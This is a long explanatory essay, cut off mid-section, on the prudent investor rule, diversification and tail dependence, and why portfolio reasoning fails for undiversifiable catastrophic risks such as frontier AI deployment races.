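# Portfolio-based prudence and catastrophic risks that cannot be diversified

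## What the prudent investor rule says and where it applies

The prudent investor rule is the standard by which American courts judge how a trustee invests. A trustee is a person or institution that holds property for the benefit of other people, the beneficiaries, on terms set by the settlor, who created the trust. Courts applying the rule look at the trust's portfolio as a whole. A holding that would be reckless as a trust's only asset can be acceptable as one among many, because the trustee can expect gains elsewhere to offset its losses. Netting out means treating a possible loss as acceptable for this reason.

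Similar reasoning is used wherever people take risks on behalf of others, and it works well when the losses are separate and survivable. It is less clear whether it works for a bet that can ruin everyone at once and that nobody can undo. The main candidate for such a bet is the deployment of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The claim that no portfolio can offset a catastrophe that strikes every holding is easily confused with the claim that nobody may risk such a catastrophe. The second claim depends on premises about value and permission that portfolio arithmetic does not supply.

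### From the prudent man to the prudent investor

The rule comes from a dispute over $50,000 that a testator named McLean left in trust to support his wife, with the capital to go afterwards to Harvard College and the Massachusetts General Hospital. His trustees bought company shares, the shares fell, and the two institutions asked the surviving trustee, Francis Amory, to make up the shortfall. In *Harvard College & Massachusetts General Hospital v. Amory* (1830), Putnam, writing for the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, refused. He reasoned that no investment was safe. A bank depends on the solvency of its debtors, land fluctuates in value and titles to it fail, and the government's own credit had sunk at the end of the last war. "Do what you will," he wrote, "the capital is at hazard." A court could require only that a trustee observe how prudent and intelligent people manage their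 own lasting investments, considering both the probable income and the probable safety of the capital. Trustees still could not speculate. They would not have been excused for buying lottery tickets, for example, even if the testator had been lucky in lotteries.

Putnam's reason for tolerating shares in insurance companies also reads like an early argument from diversification. He wrote that an insurer whose policies cover a fair proportion of all the property at risk will generally make a reasonable profit and keep its capital intact. His reasoning depends on the properties not all burning together, and he did not discuss what would happen if they did.

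American courts soon abandoned Putnam's flexibility, as Begleiter (1999) describes in *Does the Prudent Investor Need the Uniform Prudent Investor Act*. English law had confined trustees to securities backed by the Crown, and in *King v. Talbot* (1869) the New York Court of Appeals moved back towards that caution by ruling out all speculation and rejecting common stocks. From about 1850 to the early 1900s, most states also adopted "legal lists" of the investments open to trustees. Judges treated each case as a precedent for a whole category of investment, so buying on margin, venture capital and (in most cases) second mortgages and futures counted as speculative whatever else the trust owned. *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* (Palkowski) quotes a federal court in New York that, as late as 1978, described its inquiry as one into "the individual investment itself". Lawyers call this older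 standard the prudent man rule.

Its caution cost trusts money. Begleiter reports studies from around the late 1930s in which trusts in states with the flexible standard earned almost double the returns of trusts in states with legal lists. Inflation in the 1970s then hurt long-term bonds, which lawyers had considered the ideal trust investment. Economists had meanwhile developed a theory of investing based on whole portfolios, which Harry Markowitz formalized in 1952, but trustees were slow to use it because they feared liability. When the lawyer Bevis Longstreth surveyed 200 fiduciaries (people and institutions with a legal duty to act for others) for a 1986 book, a significant number believed that trust law ruled out new ventures and unconventional techniques.

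The American Law Institute, a body of judges, scholars and practitioners, adopted a new prudent investor rule in 1990. It published the rule in 1992 as part of the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, a systematic statement of the law that courts consult. In 1994 the Uniform Law Commissioners, who draft model statutes for the states, issued the Uniform Prudent Investor Act. By 2008, when the US Supreme Court counted, 44 states and the District of Columbia had enacted a version of the Act, and the remaining states had comparable standards, as Palkowski notes. Some habits from the older rule persisted after the reform. After Iowa loosened its statute, Begleiter sent a questionnaire to 239 trust departments there. The 61 that replied built portfolios on modern lines, but a significant share still worried about liability for new kinds of investment.

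### The portfolio standard

The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Reform the Standard of Fiduciary Prudence* (1995), a bill that adapted the Act for that state, includes the Act's central clause and the drafters' official comments. Under this clause, courts may not judge a trustee's decision about any one asset by itself. They must consider how it fits into "the trust portfolio as a whole" and into a strategy whose aims for risk and return reasonably suit the trust. The same words are in force today, for instance in the Utah Legislature's *Standard of care* (2025). They rule out a list of forbidden assets. In the version from the Florida House of Representatives, no investment is "taken alone, prudent or imprudent", and the rule is a test of conduct, not of resulting performance. Whether a decision was prudent therefore depends on the trustee's care, even when a careful decision loses money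 or a careless one makes it.

A few terms from decision theory help explain why the drafters thought this an improvement. Expected value is the average outcome of a bet, with each result weighted by its probability. Suppose a trust holds $1 million and someone offers it a bet on a fair coin toss that pays 2.2 times the stake on heads and nothing on tails. Staking the whole trust has an expected value of 0.5 × $2.2 million + 0.5 × $0 = $1.1 million, which is more than the trust holds now.

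Few trustees would accept the coin toss. Expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how good each outcome is, gives a reason for the refusal. Suppose the goodness of an outcome is the square root of wealth in millions of dollars. Keeping the money then scores 1, while tossing the coin scores 0.5 × √2.2 + 0.5 × 0, or about 0.74. A trustee with this scale is risk averse because each further dollar adds less than the one before, so she will give up some expected value to narrow the spread of outcomes. On Begleiter's account of the theory, investors in general behave this way and demand a premium for holding more volatile assets.

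If the trustee instead divides the fund into a hundred stakes of $10,000, each on a separate toss, the expected value is still $1.1 million. She will finish below $1 million about 18 percent of the time, but the chance of losing everything drops from one half to roughly one in 10³⁰. Expected utility rises to about 1.05, so the same risk-averse trustee should now accept the bet. The improvement depends on correlation, which measures how closely two results move together on a scale from −1 to 1. Separate tosses have a correlation of zero. If all hundred stakes depend on a single toss, the correlation is 1 and the trustee again has an even chance of losing everything.

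Ruin is a loss after which the bettor, the fund or the society cannot continue or recover. A trust that loses 30 percent can wait for markets to recover, but one that loses everything is ruined because it has nothing left to invest.

According to the drafters' comment on the central clause, an investment that might be imprudent on its own can be prudent if it is sensibly related to the trust's other assets, or even to assets outside the trust. Under the Act, a trustee must still make a reasonable effort to verify the facts that bear on an investment, and must continue to monitor it. The comment cites a 1977 California case in which the court held trustees liable after they lent on a junior mortgage over unimproved land without an appraisal, relying on unaudited accounts.

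### Compensated and uncompensated risk

The Act requires a trustee to diversify unless she reasonably determines that, "because of special circumstances", the purposes of the trust are better served otherwise. The official comment, which also accompanies the section in the Colorado Code's *Diversification* (2021), gives two examples. A trust may own a large block of shares bought so cheaply that the tax on selling them would outweigh the benefit of diversifying, or a family may want to keep its business.

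The comment justifies the duty with an example from the Arab oil embargo of 1973. Shares in international oil companies fell, while those in domestic oil producers and coal companies rose. An investor who held all of these could offset some of the losses, but one who held only the international companies suffered the full decline. The drafters call the risk of owning too few stocks uncompensated, because the market offers no extra return for it. Compensated risk is risk for which investors demand, and on average receive, a higher return.

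The comment illustrates compensated risk by comparing a start-up with a mature company in a settled industry. The example is loose by the theory's standards, because much of what can go wrong at a start-up, such as the product failing or the founder leaving, is particular to that firm. An investor with many holdings can spread that risk away, so the market need not reward it. The premium is for the part of the start-up's risk that moves with the general economy. The terms "diversifiable" and "undiversifiable" make the distinction more exact. Diversifiable risk is particular to one holding and shrinks as an investor adds independent holdings. Undiversifiable risk, of which market risk is the usual example, is common to all the holdings and remains however many she adds.

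The law treats diversifiable and undiversifiable risk very differently. According to the passages of the *Restatement (Third)* reproduced in Sarenski's *Uncompensated risk*, a failure to diversify on a reasonable basis is ordinarily a breach of the duties of caution, care and skill. A trustee's duties on undiversifiable risk are "not as distinct", in the words of the same text. She has to decide how much of it to take based on the purposes of the trust and the circumstances of the beneficiaries. The drafters contrast a trust that supports an elderly widow of modest means with one that accumulates money for a young heir to a great fortune. Both trustees should diversify, but the widow's trustee should also hold less of what can fall with the whole market, because the widow could not afford the loss.

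Even within trust law, therefore, the argument that gains on some investments offset losses on others supports only the duty to diversify. It does not apply to a loss that all of a trustee's holdings would share. For that kind of loss, the rule requires her to judge how much these particular beneficiaries can bear.

### The same reasoning in company law

Company directors get a similar licence to take risks, also for reasons that depend on diversification. In *Gagliardi v. TriFoods International* (1996), a stockholder challenged a series of board decisions that turned out to be ill-advised, according to the H2O casebook entry *Gagliardi v. TriFoods International, Inc*. Chancellor William Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery began with the principle that directors who act in good faith, without self-dealing or improper motive, are not liable to the company for its losses. He thought this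 was good for shareholders because they can own small pieces of many companies. The failure of one company then costs them little, and they do best overall if every board takes the risks that offer the highest expected return for their size. Directors who had to pay personally for failed ventures, but received only a small share of the profit from successful ones, would turn down many of those risks.

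One weakness in the argument is its prediction about how managers would behave. *the myth of shareholders’ economic interst* (2009), a blog post that quotes part of Allen's opinion, objects that no social science had shown that liability for negligence would make managers timid, and that shareholders could dismiss timid managers anyway. The objection is fair, but it doesn't affect the portfolio side of the argument, since a shareholder with many holdings can still absorb the failure of one company more easily than a shareholder with only one.

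Harms that spread beyond the company are a more serious difficulty. In the Delaware case *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Meta shareholder James McRitchie argued that if prudent investors hold the whole market, directors owe duties to them as holders of the whole market, and Meta's directors should not pursue profits that damage the rest of the economy. Laster (2024) dismissed the claim, holding that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that one corporation. The people who set up a corporation can, however, write a wider duty into its certificate of incorporation. The usual remedies for harm to outsiders are regulation or taxes on the harmful activity.

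Together, the two Delaware opinions leave a gap. A board may take large risks with its company partly because the shareholders are diversified, yet fiduciary law does not require it to consider how those risks affect the shareholders' other holdings. This gap doesn't weaken Allen's argument as long as the worst outcome is the company's own bankruptcy, because each shareholder loses only her stake in that firm. But if the worst outcome is damage to the economy in general, diversification exposes her to that damage through her other holdings, even though it protects her against the company's failure.

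### The rule against netting breaches

Trust law also has a rule against netting, but it applies only after a trustee has breached her duties. If one breach made money and another lost it, she may not subtract the profit from what she owes for the loss. The Louisiana Legislature's *Balancing losses against gains* codifies this rule, with an exception that makes the trustee liable only for the net result if the two breaches "are not distinct". Section 101 of the *Restatement (Third)* addresses the same subject for American law in general.

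English judges have enforced the rule since at least 1783, when Lord Loughborough declared that in such cases "everything shall be taken against the executor", but its limits remained unclear for two centuries. The leading modern case, *Bartlett v. Barclays Bank Trust Co* (1980), concerned a bank that held all the shares of a property company on trust and did nothing when the company's directors began to speculate in development. One project, in Guildford, made a profit, and part of that profit went into a second project near the Old Bailey in London, which was a disaster. The judge held the bank liable for the Old Bailey loss but let it deduct the Guildford gain, because both projects came from the same foolish policy.

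Textbook writers drew from *Bartlett* an exception for breaches that belong to one transaction or one wrongful policy. The UK Supreme Court narrowed that reading in *Stevens v Hotel Portfolio II UK Ltd (In Liquidation) and another* (Briggs, 2025). A director had secretly bought his own company's hotels and resold them at a large profit. The resulting dividend of about £95 million belonged in equity to the company, but he spent all of it on ventures in Qatar and lost it. A man who had dishonestly helped him argued that the gain and the loss cancelled out, since both came from one scheme and the company ended where it had started. The court rejected this argument by four to one, with Lord Burrows dissenting.

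According to Briggs, even when two breaches are connected, the wrongdoer can set off the gain from one against the loss from the other only by showing that refusing the set-off would be clearly inequitable. *Bartlett* meets that test because the bank acted in good faith and committed a single continuing breach, its failure to restrain the directors. Set-off is generally refused because gains from a breach of trust usually belong to the beneficiary already, so a trustee who offers them as payment for a loss is offering the beneficiary her own money.

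The rule against netting breaches is consistent with the portfolio standard. A loss under a prudent plan is not a breach, so there is nothing to net, and the trustee may rely on expected gains when she draws up the plan. The stricter rule applies to trustees who have already acted wrongly and want credit for a lucky result elsewhere. It suggests that benefits from one venture do not excuse recklessness in another, but it has little bearing on catastrophic bets because it governs compensation, which requires a wrongdoer who can pay and a victim who survives to collect.

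### Trust assets and AI models

The prudent investor rule governs how trustees invest and manage trust assets. A company that releases an AI model is not investing trust property, and the members of the public whom the release may help or harm are not legally beneficiaries of a trust that the company administers. The Act has no provisions on product safety, research or public risk. A court would have to find a trust, a trustee and some trust property before applying the rule to the release of a model, so it would be surprising if one had done so.

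Lawyers who apply the Act to AI sometimes ask a different question. Palkowski asks whether a trustee may delegate investment decisions to an AI system. He concludes that she probably may, if she selects the system carefully, limits what it can do and reviews its performance. He found no statute that bars AI systems from the role, but he notes that an opaque system would make it harder for a trustee to show that she had chosen prudently. In his cases the AI is the trustee's agent, and the trustee remains answerable for a fund. He does not discuss whether anyone should have released the system.

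The rule can therefore bear on frontier AI only by analogy, and only if its reasoning carries over. Under the rule, a risk that looks excessive alone may be sensible as part of a portfolio, because separate holdings are independent and gains on some offset losses on others. A trustee who follows it can normally count on her holdings not all failing together and on the fund surviving the failures that do occur. She can decide how much of the remaining risk to accept by considering the settlor's purposes and the beneficiaries' means. The developer of a frontier system has no settlor to consult, and whether failures would be separate and survivable depends on how losses from such systems would arise and spread.

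## What diversification removes and what it leaves

A portfolio's risk depends on how risky each holding is and how the holdings move together. Earlier theorists had assumed that the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent results settles close to its expected value, applied to a portfolio with enough securities. Markowitz (1952) rejected this assumption in *Portfolio Selection* because the returns on securities are "too intercorrelated", and concluded that diversification "cannot eliminate all variance".

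### The floor under a diversified portfolio

Variance measures how widely a return spreads around its expected value. It is the average squared deviation from that value, and its square root is the standard deviation, which investors usually call volatility. Covariance measures how the returns of two holdings vary together. It is positive when the two tend to do well or badly at the same time, and it equals their correlation multiplied by their two standard deviations.

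Suppose an investor divides her money equally among n holdings, so that each has a weight of 1/n. To find the variance of the whole portfolio, she can draw a grid with the holdings listed along the top and again down the side. Each of the n² cells holds the covariance of one holding with another, multiplied by both weights, or 1/n². The n cells on the diagonal pair each holding with itself, and the covariance of a holding with itself is simply its variance. The remaining n(n − 1) cells hold the covariances between different holdings. Adding up the grid gives:

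Portfolio variance = (1/n) × average variance + (1 − 1/n) × average covariance

As n grows, the first term shrinks to zero and the second approaches the average covariance, which is therefore the floor on the portfolio's variance. Krause derives the result this way for finance students in *Limits to diversification*. Equal weights keep the algebra short, but according to the lecture notes, it is enough that each holding's weight shrinks towards zero as the number of holdings increases.

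If every holding has a volatility of 30 percent and every pair has a correlation of 0.2, the average variance is 0.3² = 0.09 and the average covariance is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.018. Ten holdings give a portfolio variance of 0.009 + 0.9 × 0.018 = 0.0252, which is a volatility of 15.9 percent. A hundred holdings bring it down to 13.7 percent. No number of holdings can bring it below the square root of 0.018, or 13.4 percent. The first nine additions therefore remove about 14 percentage points of volatility, and the next ninety remove about two. With a correlation of zero, a hundred holdings would reduce the volatility to 3 percent, and further additions would keep reducing it towards zero.

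The covariance usually comes from something that affects all the holdings. Wharton's *Portfolio Variance with Many Risky Assets*, a teaching handout, separates the diversifiable and undiversifiable parts of a share's variance by comparing its returns with those of a market index. In the example above, a fifth of each holding's variance is undiversifiable, which is enough to keep almost half of the original volatility.

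The number of holdings is a poor measure of diversification. Markowitz observed that a portfolio of sixty railway securities would be less diversified than one of the same size spread across railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing, because firms in the same industry are more likely to do badly at the same time. He later named the general principle the "law of the average covariance" in *Markowitz Revisited* (1976).

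### Three sets of a hundred ventures

Volatility describes the spread of ordinary results, but the probability of ruin is more useful for judging a catastrophic bet. That probability can differ greatly between portfolios even when their individual ventures look alike. For example, an investor might hold 100 ventures, each with a 1 percent chance of failing.

In the local version, the ventures fail independently and each failure affects only that venture. The investor should expect one failure. The chance that more than five ventures fail is about one in 1,900, and the chance that all of them fail is one in 10²⁰⁰. She can safely offset the failures against the gains on the rest.

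In the common-cause version, all the ventures rely on the same component, which has a 1 percent chance of failing and would destroy every venture if it did. The expected number of failures is still one, so an investor who looked only at averages would see no difference from the local version. But she faces a 1 percent chance of ruin whether she owns one venture or a thousand. The correlation between failures is 1, so the average covariance equals the average variance, and adding holdings does not reduce her risk.

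In the contagious version, the ventures again develop faults independently, but a fault in any one destroys all the others. The investor escapes ruin only if all hundred ventures work, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6 percent. The chance of ruin is therefore 63.4 percent. Each added venture makes ruin more likely, and with 69 or more, it is more likely than not.

| Number of ventures | Chance of ruin, local | Chance of ruin, common-cause | Chance of ruin, contagious |
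|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1% | 63.4% |

An investor needs to check how far the damage from each fault could spread, as well as whether the ventures might break down for the same reason. If she checked only for shared causes, she would think the ventures in the contagious version ideal for diversification, because their faults are as independent as those in the local version.

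Adding bets of the same size increases the total that can be lost, so a large collection of bets is not necessarily safer than a single bet. Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), described a colleague who refused to stake $100 against $200 on one coin toss but offered to accept a hundred such tosses. Samuelson pointed out that the bettor could lose $10,000 on a hundred tosses. An insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers likewise doubles the range of its possible losses. Insurance becomes safer for its owners through subdivision, in which more people each take a smaller share of the risk, so the colleague should have asked for a hundred tosses at $1 against $2.

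Samuelson also proved that someone who would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth she might reach cannot rationally accept a series of such bets. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, replied that accepting long series of good bets is common and consistent with expected utility. The two results are compatible because Samuelson's condition is strict, and he warned against applying his result more broadly. A person who would refuse the toss today might accept it once she was richer, in which case she would not meet the condition.

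Neither result helps with a catastrophe that strikes everyone. Subdivision works for ships because the owner of a hundredth of a ship loses only a hundredth of its value when it sinks. But if a company's product kills everyone, dividing the ownership more finely doesn't make anyone's loss smaller, because a person with one share, or none, loses as much as the founder.

### Bets that change the other bets

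A venture that can destroy the rest of the portfolio also has to be judged differently from an ordinary asset, because its expected loss depends on the value of the other holdings. Suppose an investor has $1 million, divided into a hundred stakes of $10,000. A local venture with a 1 percent chance of failure has an expected loss of $100. A contagious venture with the same stake and chance of failure has an expected loss of $10,000, because its failure would destroy the whole fund. If the investor's other holdings double in value, the expected loss from the local venture stays at $100, while that from the contagious venture almost doubles.

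Netting out therefore fails. Gains elsewhere normally help absorb a loss, but here they add to what the investor can lose. A large enough gain from the contagious venture might still justify it, but she would have to weigh that gain against everything she owns, not just the $10,000 she put in.

Markowitz's model cannot represent such a venture. He divided portfolio selection into two stages, forming beliefs about how securities will perform and then choosing a portfolio in light of those beliefs, and his paper deals only with the second. The investor chooses the weights, while the returns are random variables that her choice does not affect. In a footnote on the simpler rule of maximizing expected return, he says that his results depend on anticipated returns being independent of the particular investor's portfolio.

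Some specialists in institutional investing think this assumption is wrong even for ordinary markets. Lukomnik and Hawley report in *MPT Paradox* that market-wide risk determines 75 to 94 percent of returns, and they complain that modern portfolio theory (MPT) gives investors no tools for reducing it. An article published by PRI, a network of institutional investors, adds that investors' own decisions affect the market's risks and returns. Beyhaghi and Hawley (2012) argue in *Modern portfolio theory and risk management* that the theory's wide adoption had unintended consequences for the financial system.

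The figure of 75 to 94 percent measures how closely returns follow the market, so it can't be used to determine how far investors can move the market. Markowitz's assumption is a good approximation for a single trustee, because buying a few hundred railway shares does not make train crashes more likely.

This approximation is much worse for a company that deploys a frontier AI system. The trustee chooses how much exposure to take to a risk that exists whatever she does. The company may create the risk by releasing the system, and its decisions about testing, access and timing change the probability of disaster. When it estimates a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, it is partly predicting its own conduct. It can also reduce the danger at the source, which the trustee usually cannot. If the danger is contagious, the company has changed the prospects of other people's assets, including those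 of people who decided to have nothing to do with it.

### Payment for shared risk

Defenders of portfolio theory can reasonably reply that those who understood it claimed that investors should receive a higher expected return for bearing shared risk, not that diversification would remove it.

The standard account of that payment is the capital asset pricing model. In his Nobel lecture, Sharpe (1990), in *Capital Asset Prices with and without Negative Holdings*, presented its central result, that expected returns rise in a straight line with market risk and not with total risk. The model measures the market risk of an asset by its beta, which is the covariance of the asset with the market divided by the variance of the market. When investors can borrow and lend at a riskless rate, the result is:

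Expected return = riskless rate + beta × (expected market return − riskless rate)

If the riskless rate is 3 percent and investors expect 8 percent from the market, an asset with a beta of 1.5 should return 3 + 1.5 × (8 − 3) = 10.5 percent on average. An asset with a beta of zero should return only 3 percent, however volatile it is, because diversification can remove its risk. *The Capital Asset Pricing Model* (Perold, 2004) describes such a risk as "in a very real way, not a risk at all".

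Some evidence suggests that the payment covers disasters as well as ordinary downturns. Shares have historically returned much more than safe assets, by a margin that economists found hard to explain. In *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (2006), Barro used the two world wars and the Great Depression to estimate the probability of economic disasters, and found that a model with disasters of that frequency and size can account for the margin. This doesn't prove that investors had such disasters in mind.

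The reply is right about trusts. A trustee who refused every undiversifiable risk could not hold any shares, and her beneficiaries would be poorer. The reply also defeats any argument that infers "nobody may take this risk" directly from "diversification cannot remove it". But it relies on two features of financial markets that a catastrophic bet might lack: somebody survives to enjoy the higher return, and the people who receive that return also bear the risk.

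A premium for a fatal risk can still be worth something to investors, even if nobody would be alive to collect it after the disaster, because they collect it in the years when no disaster happens. Similarly, a worker who takes a dangerous job can spend her wages even if the job later kills her.

The better objection is that a market cannot price this risk. Investors normally create a risk premium by selling assets that would do badly in a disaster and buying assets that would hold their value. If the disaster would destroy every asset and kill every owner, moving money between assets protects nobody. Shares in the company responsible would do no worse than government bonds, so the company need not offer investors any extra return for the danger. People who expected the end of the world might save less, which could raise interest rates, but this would affect all borrowers, not just the company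 causing the danger. A high share price for an AI developer is therefore weak evidence that investors consider extinction unlikely.

The second feature can be absent even when everyone survives. Suppose a developer has a 99 percent chance of making $10 billion and a 1 percent chance of causing $2 trillion of damage, of which it would bear $2 billion. The developer's expected gain is $9.9 billion and its expected loss is $20 million, so the venture looks excellent to the developer. The expected loss to the world as a whole is $20 billion, about twice the expected gain.

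In Sharpe's model, nobody is in the outsiders' position, because every investor chooses her own holdings and can sell a risk that pays too little. The premium depends on investors' risk tolerance, weighted by their wealth, so people with no investments have no influence on it. Outsiders may benefit from AI through cheaper services or better medicine, and this might be enough to compensate them. But no market price would show whether it was, since they never agreed to bear the risk and cannot sell it.

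### When rivals share the catastrophe

One might hope that a developer would be more careful if it stood to lose as much as everyone else. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that in a race this makes no difference. He models two rivals who are trying to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. Whoever deploys first, the leader, pays an investment cost I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, and the follower receives a share S of that value. With probability 1 − π there is a catastrophe, which costs each of them D. The expected payoffs are:

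Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player deploys as soon as leading is worth at least as much as following. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels when Tan sets them equal. The player therefore deploys once V reaches I / ((1 − 2S)π), a threshold that does not depend on the size of the catastrophe.

For example, suppose I is 1, π is 0.9, and the winner takes everything, so S is zero. Each player will then deploy once V reaches 1.1, whether D is 100 or 1,000. But with D at 100, the leader's expected payoff is negative until V reaches (1 + 10)/0.9 = 12.2, so between 1.1 and 12.2 the rivals deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". It widens as D increases, extending to 112 when D is 1,000. With D at 100, a planner who counted both players' losses would wait until V reached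 23.3.

Tan's formal condition for the region to exist does not follow from the inequality he starts with. The correct condition is D > IS / ((1 − 2S)(1 − π)). When the winner takes everything, any positive D satisfies this condition, so the main result stands.

The assumptions matter more. The players are identical and risk-neutral (they care only about expected value), and a catastrophe does the same finite harm to both. Tan also compares leading now with letting the rival lead now at the same level of safety, so waiting never makes a catastrophe less likely. His comparison with nuclear deterrence shows how much this matters. A country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive if its rival also refrains, so only attacking brings the harm of war, and a more destructive war makes attacking less attractive.

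The harm from a catastrophe, D, also affects the players' decisions again if they differ in safety. Tan shows that a player who believes its own system is safer than its rival's has an extra incentive to hurry, equal to D times the difference between the two probabilities of safety, so the more it fears a catastrophe, the faster it will race. The same algebra implies that a player who thought its rival was safer would have a reason to hold back, although Tan does not pursue this case.

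*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the premise that the rival will deploy regardless. It accepts that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but argues that such certainty is implausible and that a country can influence its opponent through deterrence and cooperation. Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. He attributes the difference from his own result to timing, because they model a choice made before the race begins and he models one made when the rival is already accelerating. In RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adding cumulative existential risk to a model of the race could also create conditions for cooperation.

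A small change to Tan's model shows how sensitive it is to this premise. Suppose that if one player waits, the other deploys with probability q, and that if neither deploys, both receive zero. If the winner still takes everything, the threshold becomes (I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D)/π. When the rival is certain to deploy, q is 1 and the threshold is 1.1, as before. With a 10 percent chance that the rival will wait, the threshold doubles to 2.2 when D is 100 and rises to 12.2 when D is 1,000. A small chance that the rival will wait should therefore count more in favour of waiting when the potential catastrophe is worse.

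## Why diversification is weakest in extreme losses

Covariance describes how holdings move together across all outcomes, but someone who fears ruin cares mainly about the worst ones. Diversification can fail in those outcomes for two reasons. Extreme losses may occur together, even among holdings whose everyday returns seem loosely connected. A single loss may also be so large that spreading it across many holdings does not make it safe. People often call both problems "fat tails", but either can occur without the other. The case against netting out a shared catastrophe depends on losses occurring together, not on their being unlimited in size.

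### How often extremes coincide

Statisticians use a copula to study how holdings move together, separately from how far each one moves. They replace each return on a holding with its rank on a scale from 0 to 1, so that the worst 1 percent of returns have ranks below 0.01. The copula of two holdings is the joint distribution of their ranks. It shows how often a bad year for one is also a bad year for the other, regardless of how much money each loses. If the holdings are independent, the probability C(u, v) that the first holding's rank is at most u and the second's is at most v equals u × v.

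Dividing C(u, u) by u gives the chance that one holding has a return in its worst fraction u, given that the other does. The tail-dependence coefficient, λ, is the value that this chance approaches as u shrinks to zero:

λ = limit of C(u, u)/u as u → 0

For independent holdings the ratio is u²/u = u, which approaches 0 as u does, so λ is 0. For two holdings that always have the same rank, the ratio is u/u = 1, so λ is 1.

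Two pairs of holdings can have the same correlation and very different coefficients. The Gaussian copula is the pattern of ranks that comes from two variables with a joint normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The t copula comes from Student's t distribution, which looks like a bell curve with heavier tails. Its tails get heavier as a parameter ν, the degrees of freedom, gets smaller. The documentation for a copula software package on Quantargo lists no tail dependence for the Gaussian copula. For a t copula with correlation ρ, the coefficient is:

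λ = 2 × T(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)))

Here T is the cumulative distribution function of a t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With a correlation of 0.5 and 4 degrees of freedom, the number inside T is −√(5 × 0.5/1.5), or −1.29. A t variable with 5 degrees of freedom falls below −1.29 about 12.7 percent of the time, so λ is about 0.25. Under a Gaussian copula with the same correlation, λ is 0.

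The limit describes infinitely rare losses, but the two copulas diverge well before that. The table shows how likely the second holding is to have a loss of a given rarity when the first has one.

| Rarity of the loss | Independent | Gaussian copula, correlation 0.5 | t copula, correlation 0.5, ν = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 5% | 24% | 34% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
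| Limit | 0% | 0% | 25% |

The Gaussian figure falls because a shared influence explains only part of each holding's return. If the correlation is 0.5 and the first holding's return is three standard deviations below average, the second's expected return is one and a half below. For the second to reach three as well, its return must fall another one and a half standard deviations for reasons unrelated to the first, and this gap grows as the losses become more extreme.

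*The t Copula and Related Copulas*, by Demarta and McNeil, builds on the representation of the t distribution as a mixture of Gaussians, in which one random factor multiplies the movements of both holdings. This factor is small in a calm year and large in a crisis, when it magnifies both returns at once. So even two holdings with a correlation of zero have a tail dependence coefficient of about 0.08 when the distribution has four degrees of freedom (ν = 4), though an investor who checked only correlations would think them unconnected.

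An investor may not be able to tell from past returns which copula is correct. Ten years of daily returns cover about 2,500 days. Over that period, she should expect both holdings to fall into their worst 1 percent on the same day about three times under the Gaussian copula and about seven times under the t copula. For the worst 0.1 percent, she should expect fewer than one such day under either. A record with no joint disasters is therefore weak evidence that they cannot happen.

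Diversification still helps somewhat when the coefficient is 0.25, because the second holding avoids an extreme loss in three out of four cases where the first suffers one. In the earlier example of a hundred ventures that all rely on one component, if one venture fails, the others are certain to fail too. Most financial holdings lie between independence and that extreme.

### Mortgage securities before 2008

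The best-known case of trouble with a copula comes from the market for collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A bank assembled a pool of loans or bonds and sold claims on it, ranked by seniority. The most junior claims absorbed the first losses, and the senior claims lost money only if losses exceeded the total value of the claims below them. Buying a senior claim was therefore a bet that large numbers of borrowers would not default together. Before 2008, many of these pools consisted of securities backed by American mortgages.

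Analysts used Gaussian copula models to estimate the probability distribution of losses on a pool. *The Formula That Killed Wall Street* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2013) draws on 114 interviews with market participants to trace how finance developed and used these models. In a simple version, each borrower has a hidden score and defaults if the score falls below a threshold. The Gaussian copula links the scores, and one correlation can describe every pair of borrowers.

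The risk of a senior claim depends heavily on the choice of copula, even when the risk of each loan stays the same. Suppose each loan in a very large pool has a 5 percent chance of default, and a claim loses money only if more than 20 percent of the loans default. If defaults were independent, the share in default would be close to 5 percent and the claim would be safe. With a Gaussian copula and a correlation of 0.1, the claim has about a 0.4 percent chance of losing money. With a t copula with 4 degrees of freedom and the same correlation, the chance is about 5.4 percent, or fourteen times as high.

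In the popular account, this formula brought down the banks. Salmon (2009), in the Wired article *Recipe for Disaster*, reports that bond investors, banks, rating agencies and regulators all adopted the method and largely ignored warnings about its limitations because it was making so much money. Markets then behaved in ways its users had not expected, and in 2008 the losses threatened the global banking system.

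Missing tail dependence was not necessarily the decisive error in this episode. An analyst who kept the Gaussian copula but raised the correlation from 0.1 to 0.3 would have put the chance of loss on the senior claim at 4.3 percent, close to the figure from the t copula. Underestimating the correlation could therefore have done almost as much damage as choosing the wrong copula. Lenders also misjudged how likely individual borrowers were to default, which no copula would have corrected.

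All of these explanations involve a common cause. House prices fell across much of the United States, so borrowers in different cities got into trouble for the same reason. The institutions also relied on one family of models, so a mistake in those models could mislead the seller of a claim, its buyer, the agency that rated it and the regulator who supervised them.

### Losses too large to share

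Independent losses can also defeat diversification if they are large enough. The usual model for such losses is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is:

P(loss > x) = (m/x)^α, for x above the minimum loss m

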